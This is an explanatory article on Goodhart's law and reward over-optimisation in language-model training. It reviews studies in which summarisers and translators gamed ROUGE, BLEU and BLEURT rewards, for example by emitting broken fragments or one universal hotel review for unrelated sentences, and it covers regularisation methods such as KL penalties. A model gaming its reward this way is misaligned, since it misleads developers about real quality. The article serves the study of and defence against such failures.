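According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them to control something. Its best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

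How badly the measure fails depends on its errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a very simple model:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Here $M$ is the measured score, $G$ is the real quality and $\xi$ is the error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a higher score means higher quality on average, but quality rises less than the score. When the two have equal variance, for example, each extra point of score brings an average of half a point of quality. *Embedded Agency* calls this regressional Goodhart and compares it to picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. A reward with this problem still improves quality, but inefficiently.

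The result is worse if very large errors are more common than very good texts, that is, if the error has a power-law distribution with a heavier tail than quality has. The highest scores then come mostly from large errors, and among the top scores, a higher score goes with lower quality.

A made-up example shows how harmless such a metric can look before anyone optimises it. Suppose that 999 summaries in 1,000 get a score exactly equal to their quality, which averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other is a trick output that is worthless but scores 0.9. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.96. Now suppose a program samples $N$ summaries and keeps the highest-scoring one.

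| Summaries sampled | Average score of the winner | Chance that the winner is a trick | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 63% | 0.27 |

Choosing from 10 or 100 summaries improves quality. Choosing from 1,000 gives the highest scores, but the quality is lower than with no selection. Over-optimisation means raising a metric past the point where quality stops improving. Reinforcement learning can reach that point faster than selection does, because training makes the trick output more probable each time the policy samples it.

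### Selecting ever harder for ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues applied this kind of selection, known as best-of-$N$ sampling, to real summaries. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, kept the highest-scoring one, and had labellers judge the results. Best-of-$N$ involves no training, so a badly tuned learning algorithm cannot explain a poor result.

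Selecting summaries for higher ROUGE scores did not consistently improve them. Quality peaked sooner and lower than with any of the three reward models that Stiennon and colleagues tested, then fell much faster. ROUGE did worse even though it had the advantage of comparing each candidate with the poster's own summary, while the reward models used only the post.

Reward models can also be over-optimised. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy hard enough against an early reward model, the model came to give higher scores to summaries that labellers liked less. These summaries still gave the rough gist of the post, but they were long and full of oddities. One describes a man who "stubbornly postponees" taking up gymnastics and ends with a plea for help. The reward model therefore delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

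Part of the trouble with ROUGE is the quality of the reference summaries. On CNN/Daily Mail, a standard dataset of news articles, labellers gave the reference summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The three sentences were about 50 per cent longer, but they still scored slightly higher after a correction for length, at 5.68. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because the editors had written it for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10, it contained information not in the article.

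A summariser that learned to reproduce these references would get a perfect ROUGE score, but people would still prefer the first three sentences of the article, which score only 39.2 on ROUGE-1. A better matching formula can't fix this, because it would still reward similarity to the reference even when the reference is a poor summary.

### A higher BLEU score that raters did not notice

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) had already tested the correlation argument on a large system. They combined the predictions of eight English-to-French models and compared the results before and after reinforcement learning. Human raters scored 500 translations from each version on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). They also rated translations from an older phrase-based system and professional reference translations.

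| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

The move from the phrase-based to the neural system raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 points, but the human rating fell by 0.02. At the earlier rate, it should have risen by about 0.14.

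Wu and colleagues offer three explanations. The sample may have been too small, the gain in BLEU may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what raters value. The first two are plausible, since a real gain of 0.14 on a six-point scale is hard to detect with 500 sentences. The experiment can't rule out a small improvement, but it found no sign of one. The gain in BLEU was also unreliable. Single models gained 0.97 points when translating into French, but their test score for German fell from 24.67 to 24.60, even though the score on the development set rose by about 0.4. The team left reinforcement learning out of its tests on Google's production data because it doubted that the method improved anything except BLEU.

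*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a definition by Skalse and colleagues under which reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect reward lowers performance on the true goal. A training stage was wasted on Google's system, but nothing got worse, so on this evidence the result was not reward hacking.

### Summaries that score well and read badly

The news summariser built by Paulus and colleagues meets the stricter definition. They trained it first with cross-entropy and then with ROUGE-L as the only reward. To check whether readers agreed with ROUGE, they took 100 test articles and had five crowdworkers rate each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). The raters saw the article but did not know which model had written each summary.

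| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both at once | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the reward alone had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst readability. Keeping a cross-entropy loss alongside the reward avoided the damage. The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences towards the end. One article reports that the racing driver Jenson Button missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The summary opens with two good sentences copied closely from the article, but then falls apart and ends:

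> The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. .

This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1. The cross-entropy model's summary of the same article scored 41.58 and was mostly complete sentences, although it included a made-up visit by Button to Azerbaijan.

The arithmetic of the F-score suggests why fragments pay. If an output $y$ matches $m$ words of the reference $y^*$, the score is

$$F = \frac{2m}{|y| + |y^*|}$$

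Adding one word to a summary adds 1 to the denominator of its ROUGE-L score, $F$. If the chance that the word lengthens the match is $p$, it also adds $2p$ to the numerator on average, so the expected score rises whenever $p$ is greater than $F/2$. With ROUGE-L at about 0.39, any word with a better than one-in-five chance of lengthening the match raises the expected score. When the model has nothing more it can summarise with confidence, a stray "in" or "and" can easily exceed that threshold, since most news summaries contain these words. Standard ROUGE programs also ignore punctuation, so the extra full stops don't lower the score.

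This is a flaw in the formula, because ROUGE rewards filler. Other versions have similar flaws. When Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. Researchers can find such flaws by studying the formula and can sometimes fix them by changing it, as CIDEr-D did with its penalty for the wrong length.

Readability also drops because ROUGE does not measure grammar. Against the reference "the cat sat on the mat", the output "mat the on sat cat the" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score. Stiennon and colleagues note that shuffling a summary's sentences hardly changes its ROUGE score. A reward that doesn't measure grammar doesn't push the model towards bad grammar, but it doesn't penalize it either, so training will sacrifice any amount of readability for the smallest gain in score. Changing the matching formula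 is unlikely to help much. The model needs another signal that depends on fluency, such as the cross-entropy loss.

ROUGE-2 was only a weak warning sign. It was a held-out metric, meaning it played no part in the reward, and it depends more on word order because it counts word pairs. It rose by 0.94 points while ROUGE-L rose by 3.59, and its final score of 15.75 was about the same as the 15.7 for copying the article's first three sentences. Because it still rose, someone who looked only at the three ROUGE scores would have concluded that the reward had worked.

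Relevance also fell, from 7.14 to 6.32, which is harder to explain because ROUGE is supposed to measure coverage of the important content. Perhaps raters gave little credit for facts in broken sentences. A fragment such as "Lewis Hamilton has" matches words in the reference but contains no information about Hamilton.

### One translation for every sentence

Learned metrics don't count words, so padding a text with common words should raise its score less. Their weaknesses are harder to predict because they can't be worked out from a formula. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, looked for these weaknesses by training translation models on one metric at a time and tracking their scores on the others. They used minimum risk training with 12 candidates per sentence, in six language directions. Besides BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET, they tested UniTE, another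 metric trained on human ratings, and BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it.

Most runs were stable, but English-to-German training on BLEURT collapsed. At its peak, BLEURT had risen by 15 per cent, while BLEU had fallen to zero and COMET had become negative. The model had learned to translate all kinds of sentences as the same garbled German hotel review. The review begins, roughly, "Location of the hotel was basically excellent", and later praises the staff as "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word that means something like "helphelpful".

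The model produced this exact text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and for another 386 it produced a version that differed by one capital letter. Together, the two account for 36 per cent of the test set. BLEURT gave the review high scores against references that had nothing to do with it:

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0.8693 |
| a | 0.8970 |
| May the sunshine always be with you. | 0.8341 |

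Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal adversarial translation. A model that has found one can ignore the source sentence and still receive the reward. They found another with BARTScore, where the German-to-English model output "Mallorca!" repeated over and over for 141 sentences. A different version of BARTScore had universal endings, which the model could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

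Yan and colleagues suggest two causes, the training data and the way a metric works. The German–English corpus contains many nearly identical hotel reviews, with sentences like "The room was clean and comfortable", so a translation model can easily end up producing one. BLEURT's training data also came partly from translation corpora, with many synthetic variations added, which may have led it to score such sentences too highly. BARTScore relies on the probabilities of a text generator, and text generators tend to give high probability to simple repetition. Both explanations fit the examples, but the researchers did not retrain BLEURT without the hotel reviews, so the first remains a hypothesis.

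Early in the run, before the collapse, COMET and UniTE improved along with BLEURT, although BLEU and BERTScore slipped. BLEURT peaked after 5,750 steps, far fewer than the 163,000 steps of cross-entropy training that came before. Yan and colleagues examined the saved version of each model that scored highest on the target metric. This is a common way to choose a final model, but here it selected the version that had collapsed.

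Two repairs worked. The first mixed the BLEURT reward with ordinary cross-entropy loss, which kept scores on the other metrics from collapsing and worked best when the reward had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. The second combined BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET in the reward, since the hotel review does not score highly on both metrics in either pair. To confirm that the repetition was gone, Yan and colleagues computed the entropy of the output sentences, which reaches its maximum of 11.55 bits when all 3,003 sentences are different. The model trained on BLEURT alone had 6.58 bits, and both models trained on pairs of metrics reached the maximum.

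This study used no human raters. The failure is obvious without them when the reference is "123", but the claim that the repaired models translate better is based on other automatic metrics, which may share flaws with the ones in the reward.

### Where blind spots come from

The hotel review is an extreme case of a general problem. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three reasons a learned metric can give high rewards to bad text even when it does well on the kind of data it was trained on.

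Noise in the human ratings can create a false pattern. If annotators happened to overrate texts containing a certain phrase, the network may learn to treat that phrase as a sign of quality. A pattern can also be real but misleading. Longer answers may be better on average because they are more informative, and a network can then learn to reward length itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this example to explain causal Goodhart, in which selecting for a feature does not improve quality because the feature did not cause the quality. Finally, the policy's outputs can drift away from the texts that people rated, so the network has to extrapolate. Pang and colleagues call this covariate shift. The hotel review fits this description well, since human raters would rarely have seen a fluent hotel review as a translation of "123".

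Ordinary testing can miss all three. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data contains the same accidental patterns and few of the strange outputs that a policy will produce later. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* similarly argues that when an algorithm changes the environment it works in, tests before deployment may not reveal the errors that appear only afterwards.

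### When people and the metric agreed

The best evidence in this group that a metric reward can help comes from grammar correction, where Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a model using a version of GLEU that penalises uncorrected errors as the reward. They had crowdworkers rank the outputs of several systems on 200 test sentences, mixed with the original sentences and human corrections. They then computed a score for each system from these rankings with TrueSkill, which rates competitors by who beats whom.

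| Output | GLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected sentences | 40.54 | −0.760 |
| Cross-entropy training | 52.75 | −0.110 |
| GLEU reward | 53.98 | 0.111 |
| Human corrections | 62.37 | 1.565 |

The human score rose along with GLEU, here and on a second set of 200 sentences. The improvement closed about 13 per cent of the gap between the cross-entropy model and human corrections. Some of it may have come from extra training, because the rewarded model had 1.2 million updates in total, compared with 900,000 for the cross-entropy model. The experiment also had no control with a random reward. Still, nothing in it suggests that the model learned to raise its GLEU score by making the text worse for readers.

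GLEU did not agree especially closely with human judgments of other systems. One older system scored 50.13 on GLEU and another 44.85, yet people ranked the lower-scoring one slightly higher. So GLEU's accuracy probably doesn't explain why the reward worked. The task may be a better explanation, because a corrected sentence keeps most of the original words, which leaves fewer ways to raise the score with an output that no reader would accept. The reward also raised GLEU by only 1.23 points, which suggests that the model changed little.

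In one translation study, a falling metric was misleading. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained four models that translate into English, using BLEURT as the reward. Each model produced ten candidates per sentence, and training widened the probability gap between the candidates with the best and worst BLEURT scores. BLEURT rose by at least 11 per cent for every language. BLEU fell for three of the four, including a drop from 28.81 to 20.75 for Japanese.

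Human raters did not see the serious damage that a loss of eight BLEU points would suggest on its own. Shu and colleagues had three crowdworkers compare pairs of translations of 50 sentences for each of three languages, and took the majority vote. The table compares the BLEURT-trained model with the model before reinforcement learning, in per cent of sentences. Coverage is how much of the content the translation keeps, and adequacy is how relevant its content is.

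| Quality | Japanese: better / worse | All three languages: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 26 / 29 | 24 / 22 |
| Fluency | 24 / 22 | 21 / 21 |
| Coverage | 22 / 20 | 23 / 17 |

Coverage was the only quality on which the BLEURT-trained model beat its starting model in every language. The lead was about nine votes over 150 sentences, which chance could easily produce, so Shu and colleagues overstate it when they call it a clear sign of improvement. Most of the crowdworkers also couldn't read the source language, so they mostly judged against the reference translation. A model trained on smoothed BLEU did better against the same starting model on adequacy, with 26 per cent of sentences rated better and 16 per cent worse. The results do show that training on BLEURT did no harm. BLEU fell by more than a quarter for Japanese, but readers rated the new translations about the same as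 the old.

Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations on which the two metrics disagreed sharply, with BLEURT rising and BLEU falling. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about equal and 5 worse. In many of the better ones, the model had chosen a word closer in meaning to the reference, such as "latest" instead of "modern" for recent scientific achievements. However, they also found that BLEURT gave clearly different scores to a constructed pair of translations that differed only in a surname, which suggests that rare words can distort its scores.

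Training on BLEURT therefore did no visible harm in one study but ruined a model in the other. The direction of translation probably explains much of this difference. Yan and colleagues found that BLEURT rose and fell with the other metrics when the output was English but diverged from them when it was German or Chinese. All four of Shu's models produced English. The studies also used different versions of BLEURT and different training losses, which may also have contributed.

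The two studies show that a drop in a held-out metric during training is hard to interpret by itself. BLEU fell in one study because the model had found other good wordings, but it also fell in the other, where the model had stopped translating. Reading a few dozen outputs would have been enough to tell which had happened.

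## Keeping the model fluent and close to where it started

Training on ROUGE alone made news summaries less grammatical because ROUGE does not measure grammar. To limit this kind of damage, developers usually regularise the objective with a term that keeps the model close to a set of reference texts or to the starting model.

Regularisation aims for fluent, on-distribution text rather than directly for quality. A text is fluent if it reads as natural language, on-distribution if the starting model would plausibly have written it for that input, and good if it serves its purpose. "The room was clean and comfortable" is fluent, but as a translation of "123" it is neither on-distribution nor good. Before reinforcement learning, the news summariser of Paulus and colleagues wrote "The Briton." as a full sentence and invented a visit to Azerbaijan. Both were on-distribution because the starting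 model wrote them, even though the first is not fluent and the second is false. An unusually good translation may be off-distribution because the starting model almost never writes that well.

Researchers often use perplexity to measure fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under some language model, so a perplexity of 32 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1/32. Strictly, perplexity measures how close a text is to what the scoring model would write, so a dull, repetitive text can have a lower perplexity than a vivid one.

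### Mixing cross-entropy training back in

Paulus and colleagues kept some cross-entropy training during reinforcement learning. Their reward loss was the self-critical one, which compares a sampled summary $y$ with the greedy summary $\hat y$:

$$L_{\text{rl}} = \big(r(\hat y) - r(y)\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

They combined it with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the reference, $L_{\text{ml}}$:

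$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{ml}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

They reasoned that a language model captures readability better than word overlap does, and that cross-entropy training produces exactly such a model.

The weight of 0.0016 on cross-entropy understates its influence, because the two losses have different scales. If a sampled summary beats the greedy one by 0.05 on ROUGE-L, the reward loss multiplies the sample's log-probability by about 0.05. The next sample may score below the greedy summary and push the model the other way, so the reward terms partly cancel. Cross-entropy always pushes the model towards the references, which is probably why a small weight is enough. Wu and colleagues had used a similar mixture for Google's translation system, with a weight of 1 on the reward and 0.017 on cross-entropy, which gave cross-entropy about ten times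 as much relative weight.

Readers preferred the summaries from the mixed loss to those from either loss alone, although the pure reward gave higher ROUGE-L scores on CNN/Daily Mail. On a second dataset, from the New York Times, the mixed loss scored almost as high as the pure reward, with a ROUGE-1 of 47.03 compared with 47.22. But fluent summaries could still be false. For the article about Jenson Button, the mixed model dropped the broken fragments and wrote "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but makes no sense.

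The mixed loss needs reference texts because $L_{\text{ml}}$ is the log-probability of a reference, so a developer who trains on unlabelled inputs with a reference-free metric can't use it. The loss also pulls the model towards any faults in the references, such as facts that are not in the article. A penalty for moving away from the starting model avoids both problems, because the starting model can assign a probability to any text.

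### The KL penalty and its optimum

The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$. For a given input,

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Each log-ratio is weighted by how often the policy writes the text, so the divergence is large when the policy often writes texts that are very improbable under the starting model. It rises much less when the policy stops writing texts that the starting model would produce. If those texts made up half of the starting model's probability and the rest keep their relative probabilities, the divergence is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

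Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the program can subtract $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ from the score of each sampled text. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so it can also give every token its own penalty.

This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling them so that they add up to 1:

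$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\pi^*(y) - \beta\log\pi_0(y) + \beta\log Z$. After substituting this into $J$, the terms in $\log \pi_0$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of this proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the basic argument for variational inference, a method of approximating probability distributions.

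Suppose the starting model can write a plain output, a better one or gibberish, and the metric wrongly gives the gibberish the highest score. With $\beta = 0.1$, the unscaled weights are $0.70 \times e^{3} = 14.1$, $0.299 \times e^{4.5} = 26.9$ and $0.001 \times e^{9} = 8.1$. Dividing each weight by their total, 49.1, gives the optimal probabilities. The table also includes average quality, calculated with gibberish scored as 0 and the other outputs at their metric scores.

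| | Starting model | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (score 0.30) | 70.0% | 58.3% | 28.6% | 0.4% |
| Better (score 0.45) | 29.9% | 41.1% | 54.8% | 3.5% |
| Gibberish (score 0.90) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 16.5% | 96.0% |
| Average score | 0.345 | 0.365 | 0.481 | 0.882 |
| Average quality | 0.345 | 0.360 | 0.333 | 0.017 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 6.50 |

As $\beta$ falls, the average score keeps rising, but quality peaks early and then collapses. The penalty only sets how much extra score an output needs to make up for a lower starting probability, so it never rules the gibberish out. The gibberish starts out 299 times less probable than the better output but scores 0.45 more, so it becomes the more probable of the two once $\beta$ falls below $0.45/\log 299$, or about 0.079.

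If all scores lie between 0 and 1, as with BLEU and ROUGE, no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as before. This limit is 28 at $\beta = 0.3$, about 22,000 at 0.1 and 485 million at 0.05. A strong penalty therefore protects against exploits that the starting model almost never writes. It protects much less when there are many such exploits, or when the starting model already writes something close to one.

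### From melodies to Bayesian inference

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, extended this penalty to sequence models trained on data. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating one note too often. A frozen copy of the original network supplied the probabilities for the penalty.

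They also tried simply adding the frozen network's log-probability to the reward. The KL penalty does more than this, as splitting it into two parts shows:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_0(y)\big] + H(\pi)$$

The first part rewards texts that are probable under the starting model. By itself, it would let the policy produce only a single sequence. The second part, the policy's entropy, rewards variety.

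The share of excessively repeated notes fell from 63.3 per cent to nearly zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's. A network trained on the music rules alone drifted until the frozen copy assigned its notes a typical probability of 0.026, about the same as random choice among the 38 possible actions.

The KL penalty worked less well when Jaques and colleagues applied the method to molecules, written as strings of characters. The model could exploit the reward by writing a single "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added penalties for both. Even then, the trained model tended to write simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and the average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They attribute this partly to the starting model, which already gave carbon a high probability; a KL penalty does little to prevent exploits that the starting model is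 likely to produce anyway.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2 in 2019. In one test, the model continued passages from books, and a sentiment classifier provided the reward. Without the penalty, training led to incoherent text, even with an entropy bonus. They also used the penalty to keep the policy within the range of texts where the reward is reliable, and to keep continuations on topic, a requirement that neither the classifier nor the instructions to their human labellers covered.

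Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at very different distances from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted $\beta$ during some runs to reach a chosen divergence:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)$$

If the target is 10 nats and the current divergence is 15, the relative error is 0.5. The clip function limits this to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2 per cent. The targets used were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, in continuations of only 24 tokens.

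Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that the KL penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, so a chat model would write only one sentence. They call this problem distribution collapse.

In their reading, the starting model is a prior, a belief about which texts are plausible before seeing any evidence. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimum $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the updated belief. Training with a KL penalty approximates this posterior. Under this reading, a badly chosen target distribution is a different fault from a failure to reach it, though the two look alike from outside. At $\beta = 0.05$ in the example above, the target is 96 per cent gibberish, so a training algorithm that came closer to it would produce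 worse text. Real training may stop well short of the target. After two million samples, the policies of Ziegler and colleagues still had clearly lower rewards than the estimated optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading does not help much with choosing $\beta$. It also does not explain why the average reward tends to grow in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training.

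### Experiments with and without the penalty

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, tested the penalty on film reviews. GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continued partial reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They trained it with PPO and adjusted $\beta$ to reach several KL targets, with higher targets allowing more drift. The share of distinct word pairs is the number of different word pairs in the outputs divided by the total number of word pairs.

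| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| KL target 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
| KL target 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| KL target 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| No KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |

Without the penalty, sentiment scores rose far more, but the text became less varied and its perplexity under GPT-2 was higher. The model had learned to add phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. The perplexity result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-2 was both the starting model and the scorer, so the penalty directly held perplexity down.

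As a more independent check, three people rated each of 100 continuations per model. Average coherence was 3.60 for the starting model, 3.46 after training with the penalty and 3.16 after training without it. Average positive sentiment was 3.10, 3.58 and 4.36, in the same order. Raters also found the unpenalised model's text much more positive, so its higher sentiment scores were not just classifier errors. But its text was less coherent, and the reward did not measure coherence.

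The KL penalty alone was not enough to keep perplexity low. Ramamurthy and colleagues normally used a discount factor of 0.95, which reduces the share of the final reward that reaches early tokens. When they set it to 1, as most work on language models does, PPO's perplexity rose to 41.0 even with the penalty, while the sentiment score reached only 0.651. They also tried NLPO, a variant of PPO that prevents the model from sampling very improbable tokens. Without the penalty, NLPO's perplexity was 41.4, so blocking improbable tokens did not replace the penalty.

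For metric rewards, comparing different starting models was more revealing. The CommonGen task requires a model to write a sensible sentence using a given set of words. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter T5 model on several metrics in turn, keeping the KL penalty throughout. SPICE is another caption metric, and coverage is the percentage of the given words that appear in the sentence.

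| Training | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original T5) | 0.203 | 6.20 | 0.115 | 91.1 |
| METEOR reward only | 0.220 | 7.25 | 0.161 | 79.7 |
| Cross-entropy only | 0.321 | 16.39 | 0.299 | 94.5 |
| Cross-entropy, then METEOR reward | 0.327 | 16.80 | 0.295 | 97.7 |
| Cross-entropy, then CIDEr reward | 0.316 | 15.50 | 0.283 | 96.3 |

The original T5 was so poor at the task that keeping the policy close to it did harm. The policy learned to repeat parts of the input, even though Ramamurthy and colleagues subtracted a point for copying. Starting from the cross-entropy model and penalising distance from that model solved the problem. Further training then brought only small gains, and using CIDEr as the reward lowered the CIDEr score. Human raters did not prefer the further-trained model's outputs on this task, although its automatic scores were better overall.

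### Whether the penalty prevents exploitation

These experiments compare a penalised run with an unrestrained one only at the end of training, so they don't show whether the penalty leads the model to better text or just keeps it from moving so far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes an experiment that separates the two. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. This let them track both the score the policy was optimising and the large model's "gold" score.

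With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score after PPO training closely followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the smaller reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ were twice $b$, for example, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 7.4 nats and fall back to its starting level at 55.

At any given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's score from the reward model used in training but not its gold score. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which had about the same effect on quality as stopping an unpenalised run early. The experiments used one family of models, a reward model as the judge and mostly default PPO settings, and the researchers warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to those settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) repeats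 the conclusion that explicit penalties often add little beyond early stopping, but it relies on earlier experiments.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The curve fit win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation.

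Strong optimisation can also produce only a small divergence. Picking the best of $N$ samples gives a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is only about 10 nats for the best of 60,000. PPO needed far more divergence than this kind of selection both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for another.

#### Heavy-tailed errors

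Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely. They write the reward as real quality plus an error. Suppose the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Then for any target, however high, some policy reaches that average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If quality itself has a light tail, such a policy can gain all of that reward from errors and be no better than the starting model.

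The proof uses a policy that makes an extreme error very slightly more likely. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, so errors above 10,000 have a probability of $10^{-12}$. Raising that probability to 0.0005 adds at least 5 to the average reward, but the divergence is only about 0.01 nats, because the policy behaves normally 99.95 per cent of the time. If the tail shrinks exponentially instead, as $e^{-t}$, the same change gives a divergence of about 5 nats.

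Kwa and colleagues also proved that the quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided that quality and error are independent, both have light tails, quality has no upper limit and the reward is continuous. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it. A metric that gives gibberish a high score also violates it.

They then examined two open reward models and found that the scores of ordinary generated text looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that wrote the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward while diverging from the original model by 13.35 nats. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore seems unlikely for those models. It is impossible for BLEU and ROUGE, because a score with an upper limit cannot have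 a heavy tail. But a model can still exploit a bounded score in ordinary ways, as the gibberish example shows.

#### Chi-squared penalties

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y)\big)^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL when the policy favours a text that was very rare under the starting model. In the example with the $t^{-3}$ tail, the KL divergence is 0.01, but the chi-squared divergence is 250,000.

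The advantage of this measure is a guarantee that uses the correlation between score and quality. Let $\rho$ be that correlation on the starting model's outputs, and let $\Delta$ be a change in an average, measured in standard deviations on those same outputs. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{score}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\,\Big)$$

The score is $\rho$ times the quality plus an error uncorrelated with quality. A small chi-squared divergence limits how much the average error can grow. The guarantee requires a positive correlation and finite variances, but not independence.

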